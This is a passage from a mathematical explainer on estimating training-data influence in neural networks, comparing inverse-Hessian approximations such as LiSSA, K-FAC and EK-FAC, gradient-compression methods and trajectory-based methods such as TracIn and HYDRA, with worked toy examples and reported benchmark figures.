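$$A^{-1} = I + (I-A) + (I-A)^2 + \ldots$$

The eigenvalues of a real Hessian can be far above 2, so the method first multiplies the damped matrix by a small step size α. Adding up the series one term at a time then amounts to the update

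$$s_{k+1} = s_k + \alpha\left[v - (\tilde{H}_k + \lambda I)\,s_k\right], \qquad s_0 = 0$$

$\tilde{H}_k$ is the Hessian of the loss on a fresh random batch. Each batch is independent of the current estimate, so sampling errors cancel on average. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) shows that these steps are identical to stochastic gradient descent on the quadratic that conjugate gradients minimizes.

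With $\sigma_{\max}$ for the largest eigenvalue, the usual condition on the step size is

$$\alpha < \frac{1}{\sigma_{\max} + \lambda}$$

When every step uses the full dataset, the iteration still converges up to twice this limit. Beyond that, the error in the steepest direction grows at every step.

The two-weight example from the previous section shows how this works. Its Hessian and query gradient are

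$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

so the exact answer is $s = (0.01, 1)$, which gives the training gradient (10, −1) its influence of −0.9. The step size has to stay below 0.01. A run with α = 0.005, no damping and the full Hessian at every step gives these values.

| Steps | Steep component (exact: 0.01) | Flat component (exact: 1) | Influence (exact: −0.9) |
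|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | +0.045 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.049 | +0.051 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.394 | −0.294 |
| 500 | 0.010 | 0.918 | −0.818 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.993 | −0.893 |

The steep component is practically finished after ten steps, because its error halves every time. The error in the flat component shrinks by only 0.5% per step. The estimated influence has the wrong sign until step 22, and it takes about 900 steps to bring the flat component within 1% of its exact value. A larger step size would speed this up, but the steep direction rules it out. At α = 0.03, the error in the steep component would double every step. (Conjugate gradients would solve this problem exactly in two steps.)

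The number of steps needed generally grows with the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the damped matrix. Damping speeds up the iteration because it raises the smallest eigenvalue. Stopping early has much the same effect as extra damping, as Wang and colleagues point out, since it leaves the solution's components in flat directions too small. Running too few steps therefore gives a more heavily damped answer than the chosen λ implies, without any warning.

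Koh and Liang ran 5,000 steps with one training example each and averaged ten repeats. This took 50,000 Hessian-vector products, fewer than the number of digit images in the training set. It worked well for logistic regression, but for deep networks, *HyperINF* (2024) cites several papers that question whether the iteration is stable or converges.

Klochkov and Liu traced part of the trouble to badly chosen settings. A single small batch can have much sharper curvature in some direction than the dataset as a whole, so a step size that is safe on average may be unsafe for the batch. They estimate the largest eigenvalue and the trace (the sum of all eigenvalues) with random vectors, and derive the settings from these:

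$$\alpha = \frac{1}{\sigma_{\max} + \lambda}, \qquad \text{batch size} \geq \frac{2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)}{\sigma_{\max}}, \qquad \text{steps} = \frac{2}{\lambda\alpha}$$

With a damping of 5, the rule recommends 150 steps with batches of at least 100 images for ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million weights. For Mistral 7B, a language model whose largest eigenvalue is about 5,600, it recommends 2,000 steps with batches of at least 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), so one ordinary text is enough for a batch. In a test on ResNet-18, batches of ten images converged more slowly than batches of 100, even when the researchers averaged ten runs with the smaller batches to equalize the amount of data.

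These step counts depend on the heavy damping. By the same rule, Mistral would need about 200,000 steps at a damping of 0.05, and even the recommended number of steps leaves the flattest directions about 14% short of their damped values. Memory is less of a concern because the solver stores only a few vectors the size of the model, but the solver has to start again for every query.

### From the Hessian to the Gauss-Newton matrix

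Structured methods avoid the iteration by replacing the Hessian with a matrix that is easy to invert. They build this matrix in several steps, and Hong and colleagues describe what each step discards.

The curvature of the training loss has two origins. The loss is a curved function of the network's outputs, and the outputs are a curved function of the weights. Let $u_i$ be the network's outputs on example $i$, and let $J_i$ be their Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of each output with respect to each weight. With $g_i$ and $H_i^{(u)}$ for the gradient and Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs, the Hessian splits exactly into

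$$H = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i J_i^\top H_i^{(u)} J_i}_{G} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_k [g_i]_k \nabla^2 u_{i,k}}_{R}$$

$G$, the Gauss-Newton matrix, keeps the curvature of the loss and drops $R$, which contains the curvature of the network. If the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, so any positive damping makes it invertible.

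Consider a network that multiplies its input by two weights in succession, $u = w_1 w_2 x$, with a single training example that has input 1 and target 4. At $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, with half the squared error as the loss,

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Hessian has eigenvalues 3 and −1, and the Gauss-Newton matrix has eigenvalues 2 and 0. They differ because the network outputs 1 instead of the target 4, and $R$ multiplies the network's curvature by this error. If the target were 1, the error would be zero and the two matrices would be identical.

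The replacement is exact when the outputs are linear in the weights or when the loss on every example has zero gradient with respect to the outputs. Minimizing the average loss does not guarantee the second condition, because the errors on individual examples can cancel out. The replacement is also nearly exact for extremely wide networks when training barely changes the derivatives of their outputs with respect to the weights. With piecewise linear activations such as ReLU, $R$ can be nonzero only for pairs of weights in different layers, so $G$ has the right curvature within each layer but can be wrong about how layers interact.

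### One block per layer

$G$ is as large as the Hessian. The next step keeps only the entries for pairs of weights in the same layer:

$$G \approx \begin{pmatrix} G_1 & & \\ & \ddots & \\ & & G_L \end{pmatrix}$$

Each layer's block of the Hessian can be inverted separately, so the computation scales with the sum of the cubes of the number of weights in each layer, rather than the cube of the total number of weights.

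This discards the interactions between layers. If increasing a weight in one layer has the same effect on the outputs as increasing a weight in another, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the outputs unchanged, and the exact $G$ has zero curvature in that direction. In the two-weight network, that direction is (1, −1), an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue 0. With each weight as its own layer, the block version is the identity matrix, which has a curvature of 1 in every direction.

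The approximation is exact when changes in different layers affect the outputs in unrelated ways, meaning that the products $J_a^\top H^{(u)} J_b$ for two different layers $a$ and $b$ average to zero. Hong and colleagues cite a proof that, in networks with one hidden layer and random weights, the entries between blocks become negligible compared with those within blocks as the number of output classes grows. This is encouraging for language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens, but the proof does not cover them because they have many layers and trained weights.

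### K-FAC

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the Hessian alone has $10^{12}$ entries. K-FAC, or Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, approximates the block using two small matrices. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced the method to speed up training.

For the standard losses, the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Fisher information matrix, which averages the products of gradients with themselves:

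$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[g\,g^\top\right]$$

The average runs over the training inputs, with labels that the model's own predictions generate. Let $a$ be a layer's inputs and δ the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs (before the activation function). The gradient for the layer's weight matrix is $\delta a^\top$, so the layer's block is

$$G_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[a a^\top \otimes \delta\delta^\top\right] \approx \mathbb{E}\left[a a^\top\right] \otimes \mathbb{E}\left[\delta\delta^\top\right] = A \otimes S$$

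The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix by multiplying each entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. K-FAC replaces an average of products with a product of averages. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so inverting two matrices of 1,000 rows takes the place of inverting one with a million. *Brand New K-FACs* (2022) gives the resulting rule for a gradient $V$ arranged as a matrix of outputs by inputs:

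$$(A \otimes S)^{-1}V \;\to\; S^{-1}\, V A^{-1}$$

K-FAC ignores any relationship between the size of a layer's inputs and the size of its output gradients on the same example. For a single weight with input $a$ and output gradient $\delta$, the exact curvature is the average of $a^2\delta^2$, but K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$ by the average of $\delta^2$. With two equally likely examples, if $a$ and $\delta$ are both 2 on one and both 0 on the other, the exact curvature is 8. If $a$ is 2 and $\delta$ is 0 on one example, and the values are swapped on the other, the exact curvature is 0. K-FAC gives 2 × 2 = 4 in both cases.

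The K-FAC approximation is exact if the inputs and output gradients are independent. Martens and Grosse doubted that any realistic assumptions would make it exact, though it reproduced the coarse structure of the true matrix in a small digit-recognition network. *Eigenvalue Corrected Noisy Natural Gradient* (2018) cites a later proof that it is exact for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions. K-FAC has several versions for different curvature matrices, and *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) explains how to check each version against the matrix it approximates.

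### EK-FAC

An eigenvalue of $A \otimes S$ is always an eigenvalue of $A$ times an eigenvalue of $S$. The layer in the storage example has a million eigenvalues, but K-FAC builds them all from two lists of a thousand. George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, removed this restriction. Their method, EK-FAC, keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors $U = U_A \otimes U_S$ and measures the curvature along each one directly as the average squared gradient:

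$$G_\ell \approx U \Lambda^* U^\top, \qquad \Lambda^*_{kk} = \mathbb{E}\left[(U^\top g)_k^2\right]$$

For the single weight above, this gives the correct values of 8 and 0.

For the layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the storage compares as follows.

| Representation | Numbers stored | Size at four bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Exact block | $10^{12}$ | 4 TB |
| Diagonal only | $10^6$ | 4 MB |
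| K-FAC | $2 \times 10^6$ | 8 MB |
| EK-FAC | $3 \times 10^6$ | 12 MB |

EK-FAC stores two eigenvector matrices and one corrected eigenvalue per weight. Storing only the diagonal takes less memory, but it treats every weight as independent of the others, which George and colleagues call very crude.

They prove that no other eigenvalues for these eigenvectors give a closer approximation to the true block, measured by the sum of squared errors over its entries, so EK-FAC is never worse than K-FAC by that measure. But they caution that a better approximation of a matrix does not guarantee a better approximation of its inverse, which is needed to compute influence. The inverse depends mostly on the small eigenvalues, which have little effect on the sum of squared errors.

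EK-FAC is exact for a layer if K-FAC's eigenvectors are the true ones. Otherwise, the corrected eigenvalues give the right curvature along slightly wrong directions. Unlike LiSSA, EK-FAC does not become more accurate if it runs longer. Its advantage is that an investigator can compute the factors once and reuse them for every query, and damping only requires adding λ to each stored eigenvalue. ASTRA, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses EK-FAC to speed up a LiSSA-style iteration.

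### Compressing the gradients

Even with an efficient inverse, the investigator must either store the gradients of all the training examples or recompute them for each new query. Storing them in full is rarely possible, because a single gradient of a model with 8 billion weights takes 16 GB (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*). Several methods therefore shrink the gradients and the curvature matrix together.

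**Arnoldi iteration** finds the steepest directions of the Hessian. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by the Hessian repeatedly, and removes from each result whatever overlaps with the earlier ones. The Hessian restricted to these few directions is a small matrix, and its eigenvectors yield good estimates of the steepest directions of the full one. Schioppa and colleagues applied the idea to influence functions in 2022. With $q_j$ for the eigenvectors and $r$ for the number kept,

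$$\text{influence} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{r} \frac{(q_j^\top \nabla f)(q_j^\top \nabla L)}{\sigma_j}$$

The method reduces each gradient to $r$ numbers, but it drops the flat directions, in which the weights move furthest. In the two-weight example with curvatures 100 and 1, keeping only the steep direction gives an influence of +0.1 instead of −0.9. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that, on a small language model, Arnoldi iteration gave poor estimates and used roughly 120 times as much compute as EK-FAC for each pair of examples.

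**Random projection** doesn't try to pick out special directions. TRAK, the method that Park and colleagues introduced along with the LDS, multiplies each gradient by a random matrix $P$ with far fewer columns than rows. Dot products between the shortened vectors $\tilde{g} = P^\top g$ stay close to the originals on average. The curvature matrix also becomes small enough to invert, since it now comes from the $N$ shortened training gradients, stacked as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$:

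$$\text{score} = \tilde{g}_q^\top \left(\Phi^\top \Phi + \lambda I\right)^{-1} \tilde{g}_m$$

The random matrix can be huge. Shrinking the gradient of the 1,000-by-1,000 layer to 1,024 numbers requires a matrix with about a billion entries. LoGra, which Choe and colleagues proposed in 2024, projects the layer's inputs and outputs separately. Reducing each from 1,000 dimensions to 32 also gives 1,024 numbers but requires only 64,000 random entries.

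Random projection nearly preserves dot products, but it still introduces an error when the matrix is inverted. Inverting a projected matrix gives a different result from projecting its inverse, because each random direction mixes directions of high and low curvature, and the mixture has high curvature. The product $\Phi^\top\Phi$ also differs from the Gauss-Newton matrix, although papers often call it that. It uses gradients for the actual training labels, and Heo and colleagues distinguish this "empirical" Fisher matrix from the true one, which uses labels drawn from the model's predictions.

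**DataInf**, from Kwon and colleagues in 2024, avoids both projection and iteration by exchanging two operations. The formula requires the inverse of an average over training examples, and DataInf takes the average of the inverses:

$$\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

Each inverse on the right has a closed form, the Sherman-Morrison formula:

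$$\left(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(I - \frac{g_i g_i^\top}{\lambda + \|g_i\|^2}\right)$$

The exchange is exact only if $g_i g_i^\top$ is the same for every example. For a single weight with squared gradients of 1 and 9 on two examples and a damping of 1, the correct inverse is 1/6, or about 0.17, but DataInf gives 0.30. The error is more serious in large layers. Each term in the sum corrects for curvature in only one direction, so the averaged correction adds up to less than a full correction for one direction, however many steep directions the layer has. Nearly all other directions keep the multiplier 1/λ, so the result is close to a plain dot product of gradients. The problem is milder in small layers, and DataInf's experiments focused on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains small added matrices.

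### Storage methods from 2026

Projection-based methods become more accurate as the projected gradients get longer, but longer gradients take more disk space and more time to read. LoRIF compresses them again. A layer's projected gradient is a matrix, for example 32 by 32, and LoRIF approximates it as the product of one column and one row, or a sum of a few such products. One product takes 64 numbers to store instead of 1,024. Li and colleagues found that using the saved space for longer projections improved the results more than using it to store each gradient more precisely.

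For the curvature, LoRIF keeps the $r$ steepest directions of the projected training gradients, with $V_r$ for the directions and $\sigma_j$ for the curvature along them:

$$(H + \lambda I)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[I - V_r\, \mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_j + \lambda}\right) V_r^\top\right]$$

This method treats the remaining directions as perfectly flat, whereas Arnoldi iteration deletes them. In the two-weight example with a damping of 1, keeping only the steep direction gives an influence of about −0.90. The exact damped value is −0.40, so the estimate has the right sign but more than twice the correct magnitude.

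Li and colleagues tested LoRIF on GPT-2 small, with about 233,000 training examples and 487 queries.

| Method | LDS | Storage | Time for all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, gradients recomputed | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoGra, long projections | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, high storage | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGra, medium projections | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 seconds |
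| LoRIF, medium storage | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| Gradient dot product, long projections | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |

Every stored-gradient method is less accurate than EK-FAC but answers new queries in seconds or minutes. These times exclude the initial pass to compute and store the gradients, which is only worthwhile if there are many queries. In a separate test, the researchers removed 50 examples one at a time from a task with 1,024, retraining with 50 paired seeds to average out the noise. The measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.40 with LoRIF's scores and 0.36 with LoGra's.

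EOGP, the one-bit method of Heo and colleagues, goes further and stores only the sign of each number. It first multiplies both gradients by $(G + \lambda I)^{-1/2}$, the square root of the damped inverse, so that the influence becomes their dot product. EK-FAC supplies the directions for this step, and EOGP keeps those with the largest eigenvalues. It then uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to choose a smaller set within them. Finally, it stores one bit per remaining coordinate and, for each weight matrix, one number for the average size. The query's gradient stays at full precision.

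Keeping the steep directions may look like Arnoldi's mistake, but there is a reason for it. Although the inverse multiplies flat directions the most, a typical training gradient has little in them to multiply. Its average square along an eigenvector is roughly the eigenvalue itself, so after the transformation the direction's average squared size is

$$\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_j + \lambda}$$

A direction's contribution is close to 1 if its curvature is much larger than the damping and close to 0 if its curvature is much smaller. An approximation can therefore safely drop directions with curvature well below the damping, as long as it keeps enough of those above it, but Arnoldi iteration usually keeps too few.

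On GPT-2, EOGP had a higher LDS at 96 KB per example than LoGra, LoRIF and another compression method had at 1,536 KB. At 384 KB, its LDS came close to that of K-FAC with uncompressed gradients, which take 162 MB each. For models with 1 to 32 billion weights, retraining would have taken too much compute, so Heo and colleagues checked only whether the compressed scores ranked examples as EK-FAC does. High agreement means that compression loses little, but the scores would still share any errors in EK-FAC. The per-example sizes also leave out the correction matrices that all examples share. In the 32-billion-weight model, each weight matrix needs one of about 1 GB, and the reported sizes imply roughly 450 of them.

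### The approximations side by side

| Method | Assumption | Cost | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damping | Very flat directions matter little | Almost none | Effects in flat directions come out too small |
| Conjugate gradients | Positive eigenvalues, same matrix at every step | One pass over the data per step, for each query | Stopping early, noise from batches |
| LiSSA | Positive eigenvalues, small enough step size | Hundreds to thousands of batch products for each query | Unfinished flat directions, noise from batches |
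| Gauss-Newton matrix | Network nearly linear in its weights, or every example well fitted | About the same per product as the Hessian | No curvature from the network itself |
| One block per layer | Layers do not interact | A separate inverse for each layer | Missing interactions between layers |
| K-FAC | A layer's inputs and output gradients are independent | Two small matrices per layer, shared by all queries | Wrong eigenvalues and eigenvectors |
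| EK-FAC | K-FAC's eigenvectors are correct | K-FAC plus one number per weight | Wrong eigenvectors |
| Arnoldi iteration | A few steep directions are enough | Many Hessian products once, then short vectors | Missing flatter directions |
| TRAK, LoGra | Random projection preserves influence | One short vector per example and a small inverse | Mixing of steep and flat directions |
| DataInf | Averaging and inverting can change places | A closed formula, with no iteration | Too little correction for curvature |
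| LoRIF | Projected gradients are close to low rank | A few short vectors per layer and example | Truncation in addition to projection error |
| EOGP (one-bit) | Signs and an average size are enough | One bit per coordinate, plus large shared matrices | Rounding, dropped directions and EK-FAC's errors |

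## The case for following the training trajectory

The inverse-Hessian formula assumes that the model is at a minimum of its training loss, and computing the inverse exactly would not remove that assumption. Developers rarely train large networks to a minimum. They often stop when the loss on held-out data stops improving, and many language models are trained on their data for only one pass. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, conclude that an attribution method for deep learning can seldom rely on the conditions that hold at a minimum.

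A deep network's loss also has many minima, and deleting a training example may send the optimizer towards a different one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) stress in *HYDRA* that training uses the same example repeatedly, so the effect of even a slight change in how much that example counts can build up until the run ends somewhere else. The curvature around the old end point gives no information about the loss at the new one. In a perfectly flat direction of the loss, the final position depends on the starting weights and every update during training.

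The order of the data matters too. Suppose the model trains on the numbers 1, 2 and 6 from the earlier example once each, in separate steps, starting from $w = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.5. Each step then moves $w$ halfway towards the current number.

| Order | Final $w$ | Final $w$ without the 6 | True change | Influence function at the final $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1 | 1.75 | 1 | −0.75 | −1.42 |
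| 2, 1, 6 | 3.5 | 1 | −2.5 | −0.83 |

When the 6 comes first, it moves $w$ by 3 and the two later steps each halve that effect, whereas no later step reduces its effect when it comes last. The influence function ranks the two cases in the wrong order because it depends only on how far the final weight is from 6. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) points out that, for the same reason, it gives two identical training examples the same score wherever they appeared in training. Bae and colleagues raise a larger version of the problem. If a developer trains on one dataset and then on another, the second stage may partly undo the first, yet the formula treats the final weights as optimal for both.

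### Differentiating through every step

Unrolling applies the derivative to the training procedure itself. As before, multiply the loss of one example $z_m$ by $1+\varepsilon$. A step of gradient descent becomes

$$\theta_{k+1}(\varepsilon) = \theta_k(\varepsilon) - \eta_k\left[\nabla J(\theta_k(\varepsilon)) + \frac{\varepsilon}{N}\nabla L(z_m, \theta_k(\varepsilon))\right]$$

Every set of weights after the first now depends on ε. Deletion means ε = −1, so the predicted effect of deletion after $k$ steps is $\Delta_k = -d\theta_k/d\varepsilon$, evaluated at ε = 0. Differentiating both sides gives

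$$\Delta_{k+1} = (I - \eta_k H_k)\,\Delta_k + \frac{\eta_k}{N}\nabla L(z_m, \theta_k), \qquad \Delta_0 = 0$$

where $H_k$ is the Hessian at the weights of step $k$. The last term is the push that the example gives the weights in this step, which deletion would undo. The first term carries forward the effect of the earlier pushes. In a curved direction, gradient descent corrects part of any displacement, so old effects shrink. They persist in a flat direction and grow where the loss curves downwards. With random batches, $H_k$ is the Hessian of the batch, the batch size replaces $N$, and the last term appears only in steps that use the example.

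After the final step $T$, the predicted influence is the query gradient times the accumulated effect:

$$\text{influence}(z_m) \approx \nabla f(z_q, \theta_T)^\top \Delta_T$$

The derivation uses second derivatives but no minimum and no matrix inverse, so it needs no damping.

### The three numbers partway through training

Now every step uses all three numbers, again starting from $w = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.5. Three steps take $w$ to 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625, short of the minimum at 3. Without the 6, the same three steps take $w$ to 0.5, 0.83 and 1.06, so the true change in the final $w$ from removing the 6 is −1.57.

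This comparison drops the gradient of the 6 but still divides the sum by three. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) uses the same convention. Dividing by two would give a change of −1.31. The choice of divisor makes no difference at a minimum of the loss, but partway through training it acts like a change of learning rate.

For unrolling, the gradients of the loss on the 6 at the start of each step are −6, −4.5 and −3.75. Multiplied by $\eta/N = 1/6$, they give pushes of −1, −0.75 and −0.625. The Hessian is 1, so each step halves whatever came before:

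$$\Delta_1 = -1, \qquad \Delta_2 = 0.5(-1) - 0.75 = -1.25, \qquad \Delta_3 = 0.5(-1.25) - 0.625 = -1.25$$

The influence function at the unfinished weight gives $(2.625 - 6)/3 = -1.125$. Adding the three pushes without any halving gives −2.375. The estimates change as training goes on.

| Steps | True change | Unrolling | Influence function | Plain gradient sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −1.500 | −1.000 |
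| 3 | −1.569 | −1.250 | −1.125 | −2.375 |
| 5 | −1.604 | −1.125 | −1.031 | −3.469 |
| 10 | −1.523 | −1.009 | −1.001 | −5.999 |
| 20 | −1.500 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −11.000 |

Unrolling is exact after one step and more accurate than the influence function after three or five, but by step ten the two give almost the same estimate, and both miss a third of the true change. Knowing the trajectory does not help with this error, because unrolling also extrapolates from a tiny change to a full deletion. Unrolling works well for small changes. For example, cutting the weight of the 6 by a tenth changes the three-step result by −0.128, and unrolling predicts −0.125. The plain sum grows by half a unit per step without limit.

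### How unrolling becomes the inverse-Hessian formula

Once the weights stop moving, the Hessian and the example's gradient stay constant. If the eigenvalues of $\eta H$ lie between 0 and 2, the effects of earlier pushes fade away, and what remains after $K$ more steps is

$$\Delta \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}(I - \eta H)^j\,\nabla L(z_m, \theta)$$

The sum is the beginning of the Neumann series for $(\eta H)^{-1}$. As $K$ grows, the learning rate cancels:

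$$\Delta \to \frac{\eta}{N}(\eta H)^{-1}\nabla L(z_m, \theta) = \frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m, \theta)$$

Unrolling therefore converges to the influence function after enough training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this limit that does not require a convex loss but does require other conditions.

How much training is enough depends on the curvature. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue σ, the $K$ steps multiply the example's gradient by

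$$\frac{1 - (1-\eta\sigma)^K}{\sigma}$$

where the inverse Hessian would multiply it by $1/\sigma$. With a learning rate of 0.1, a direction with curvature 1 gets within 1% of the limit in 44 steps. A direction with curvature 0.0001 needs 100,000 steps to get even 63% of the way, and deep networks have a great many nearly flat directions. This is probably the best mathematical argument for the trajectory view, since in those directions real training never comes near the limit that the formula describes. In a perfectly flat direction the multiplier is $\eta K$, which is large but finite, so stopping early has much the same effect as a damping of $1/(\eta K)$.

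LiSSA uses the same recursion to solve for the inverse-Hessian-vector product, as Hara and colleagues note. In the two-weight example, LiSSA's influence after 100 steps was −0.294, far from the exact −0.9. But −0.294 would be the correct derivative if the training sample's weight in the loss changed only during the last 100 steps of training, with the same learning rate of 0.005.

### SGD-influence and the cost of storing a run

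The recursion above follows one training example forward and gives its effect on any query. An investigator usually has one query and thousands of training examples, and then it takes less work to go backwards. Start with the query gradient, $u_T = \nabla f$, and carry it back through the steps:

$$u_k = (I - \eta_k H_k)\,u_{k+1}, \qquad \text{influence}(z_m) \approx \sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\frac{\eta_k}{N}\,u_{k+1}^\top \nabla L(z_m, \theta_k)$$

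In the three-number example, a one-unit change in $w$ after the third, second or first step changes the final $w$ by 1, 0.5 or 0.25, respectively. Multiplying each of the 6's pushes by the factor for its step gives $-0.625 - 0.375 - 0.25 = -1.25$, as before. The same three factors apply to the 1 and the 2.

SGD-influence, the method of Hara and colleagues, retraces the training run step by step. It includes the Hessian of every batch, applied through Hessian-vector products, and ignores only the second-order effects of deleting an example. It needs the batch, the learning rate and a full copy of the weights from each step, which for 1,000 steps of GPT-2 small would take about half a terabyte. On convolutional networks trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data), retracing only the last epoch worked about as well for removing harmful images, but this shorter version misses any effect an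 example had in earlier epochs. SOURCE, the method of Bae and colleagues, avoids storing every step by approximating this calculation from a few checkpoints.

Hara and colleagues tested the full method on three datasets cut down to 200 training examples each. They left out each example in turn and retrained from the same starting weights with the same batches. For logistic regression, Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, averaged between 0.93 and 0.95 for SGD-influence and between 0.70 and 0.85 for Koh and Liang's formula. For networks with two layers of eight units, the ranges fell to 0.45 to 0.75 for SGD-influence and 0.27 to 0.54 for the formula. The test suits SGD-influence because the reruns measure exactly the quantity it approximates. Seed noise can't explain the lower figures for networks, since the starting weights and batches were held fixed.

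The linear approximation is the likely cause. For non-convex losses, Hara and colleagues prove an error bound that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to the AdamW optimizer in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* and found that its estimates agreed less with reruns at higher learning rates and when more training followed the deleted step.

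### TracIn and HYDRA: leaving out the curvature

The Hessian products are the expensive part of each step, so two methods omit them. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced, starts from a different question, namely how much each training example contributed to the fall in the query's loss between the start and the end of training. If every step uses one example, the idealized answer credits that example with the change in the query's loss during the step. The credits then add up exactly to the total fall. A first-order approximation of each change gives

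$$\text{TracIn}(z_m) = \sum_{k:\, z_m \text{ used}} \eta_k\, \nabla L(z_q, \theta_k)^\top \nabla L(z_m, \theta_k)$$

When training uses batches, each term is also divided by the batch size. On a small digit-recognition network, these approximations had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss at individual steps.

This is the plain gradient sum from the table, with the query's gradient recomputed at each step. After ten steps, the sums for 1, 2 and 6 are +2.33, +0.67 and −6.00. They total −3.00, the negative of the change in $w$, which moved from 0 to 3.00. The sums correctly account for how each number moved the weight, however large they grow. They are poor predictions of the effect of deletion, because without the 6, the other two numbers would have pushed the weight less in the opposite direction. The plain sums do rank the three numbers correctly, but with several weights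 of different curvature even the ranking can be wrong, as when the gradient dot product had the wrong sign in the two-weight example.

Pruthi and colleagues argue for measuring how much each example contributed during training, rather than the usual effect of deleting it. Deleting one of several near-copies may change almost nothing, whereas TracIn gives credit to each. That is reasonable for an explanation, but someone deciding what to delete needs to know the effect of deletion.

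In practice, TracIn replaces the steps with a handful of checkpoints $\theta_{t_i}$:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z_m) = \sum_{i} \eta_i\, \nabla L(z_q, \theta_{t_i})^\top \nabla L(z_m, \theta_{t_i})$$

The derivation assumes that each example appears once between checkpoints and that the learning rate is constant between them. The formula no longer depends on the order of the data, so identical examples get identical scores again. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an improvement because the order would be different in another run.

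"Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" evaluates TracIn mainly by searching for mislabelled examples. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels changed, the top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, while that of influence functions contained fewer than half. Both methods used only the network's last layer, and finding wrong labels is weak evidence that a method's predictions are accurate. An early checkpoint found more of the mislabelled deer and frogs, and a later one more of the trucks, probably because the network learned those classes at different times. This side result is more relevant to following the trajectory, since no single checkpoint would have given both lists.

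HYDRA keeps the forward recursion but sets the Hessian of the data loss to zero. With weight decay γ, a penalty that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, this leaves

$$\Delta_{k+1} = (1 - \eta_k\gamma)\,\Delta_k + \frac{\eta_k}{N}\nabla L(z_m, \theta_k)$$

A second version includes momentum, the running average of past gradients that many optimizers use. Unlike TracIn, HYDRA uses the query's gradient only at the final weights. Without weight decay, HYDRA also gives −2.375 for the three-step example.

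Chen and colleagues prove that the error from dropping the Hessian is bounded, but with a constant learning rate the bound is

$$\|\text{error}\| < \frac{L M}{\gamma}$$

where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change and $M$ limits the size of the true derivative. With $L = 1$ and a weight decay of 0.0005, the theorem allows an error 2,000 times as large as $M$, so it offers little reassurance for ordinary networks.

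HYDRA did much better in tests than the bound guaranteed. On a network of about 62,000 weights, its ranking of 500 clothing images had a correlation of 0.986 with the ranking from full unrolling, compared with 0.820 for influence functions. It got the sign of the influence wrong for 1.4% of the images, compared with 13% for influence functions. Dropping the Hessian also cut the time to trace 20,000 images through one epoch of a larger network from 49 hours to about 3 minutes. But Chen and colleagues used full unrolling as the ground truth and did not retrain without the images. Their test therefore shows that HYDRA approximates unrolling well on one small network, but not that either method predicts the effect of deleting an image from the training set.

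### Data value embedding

Wang, Song and colleagues wanted to keep the curvature and the order of the data while still answering new queries quickly. Their method, data value embedding, computes one vector for each use of a training example. For an example used at step $k$, the vector is its gradient after passing through all the later steps:

$$v_m = \eta_k\,(I - \eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I - \eta_{k+1}H_{k+1})\,\nabla L(z_m, \theta_k)$$

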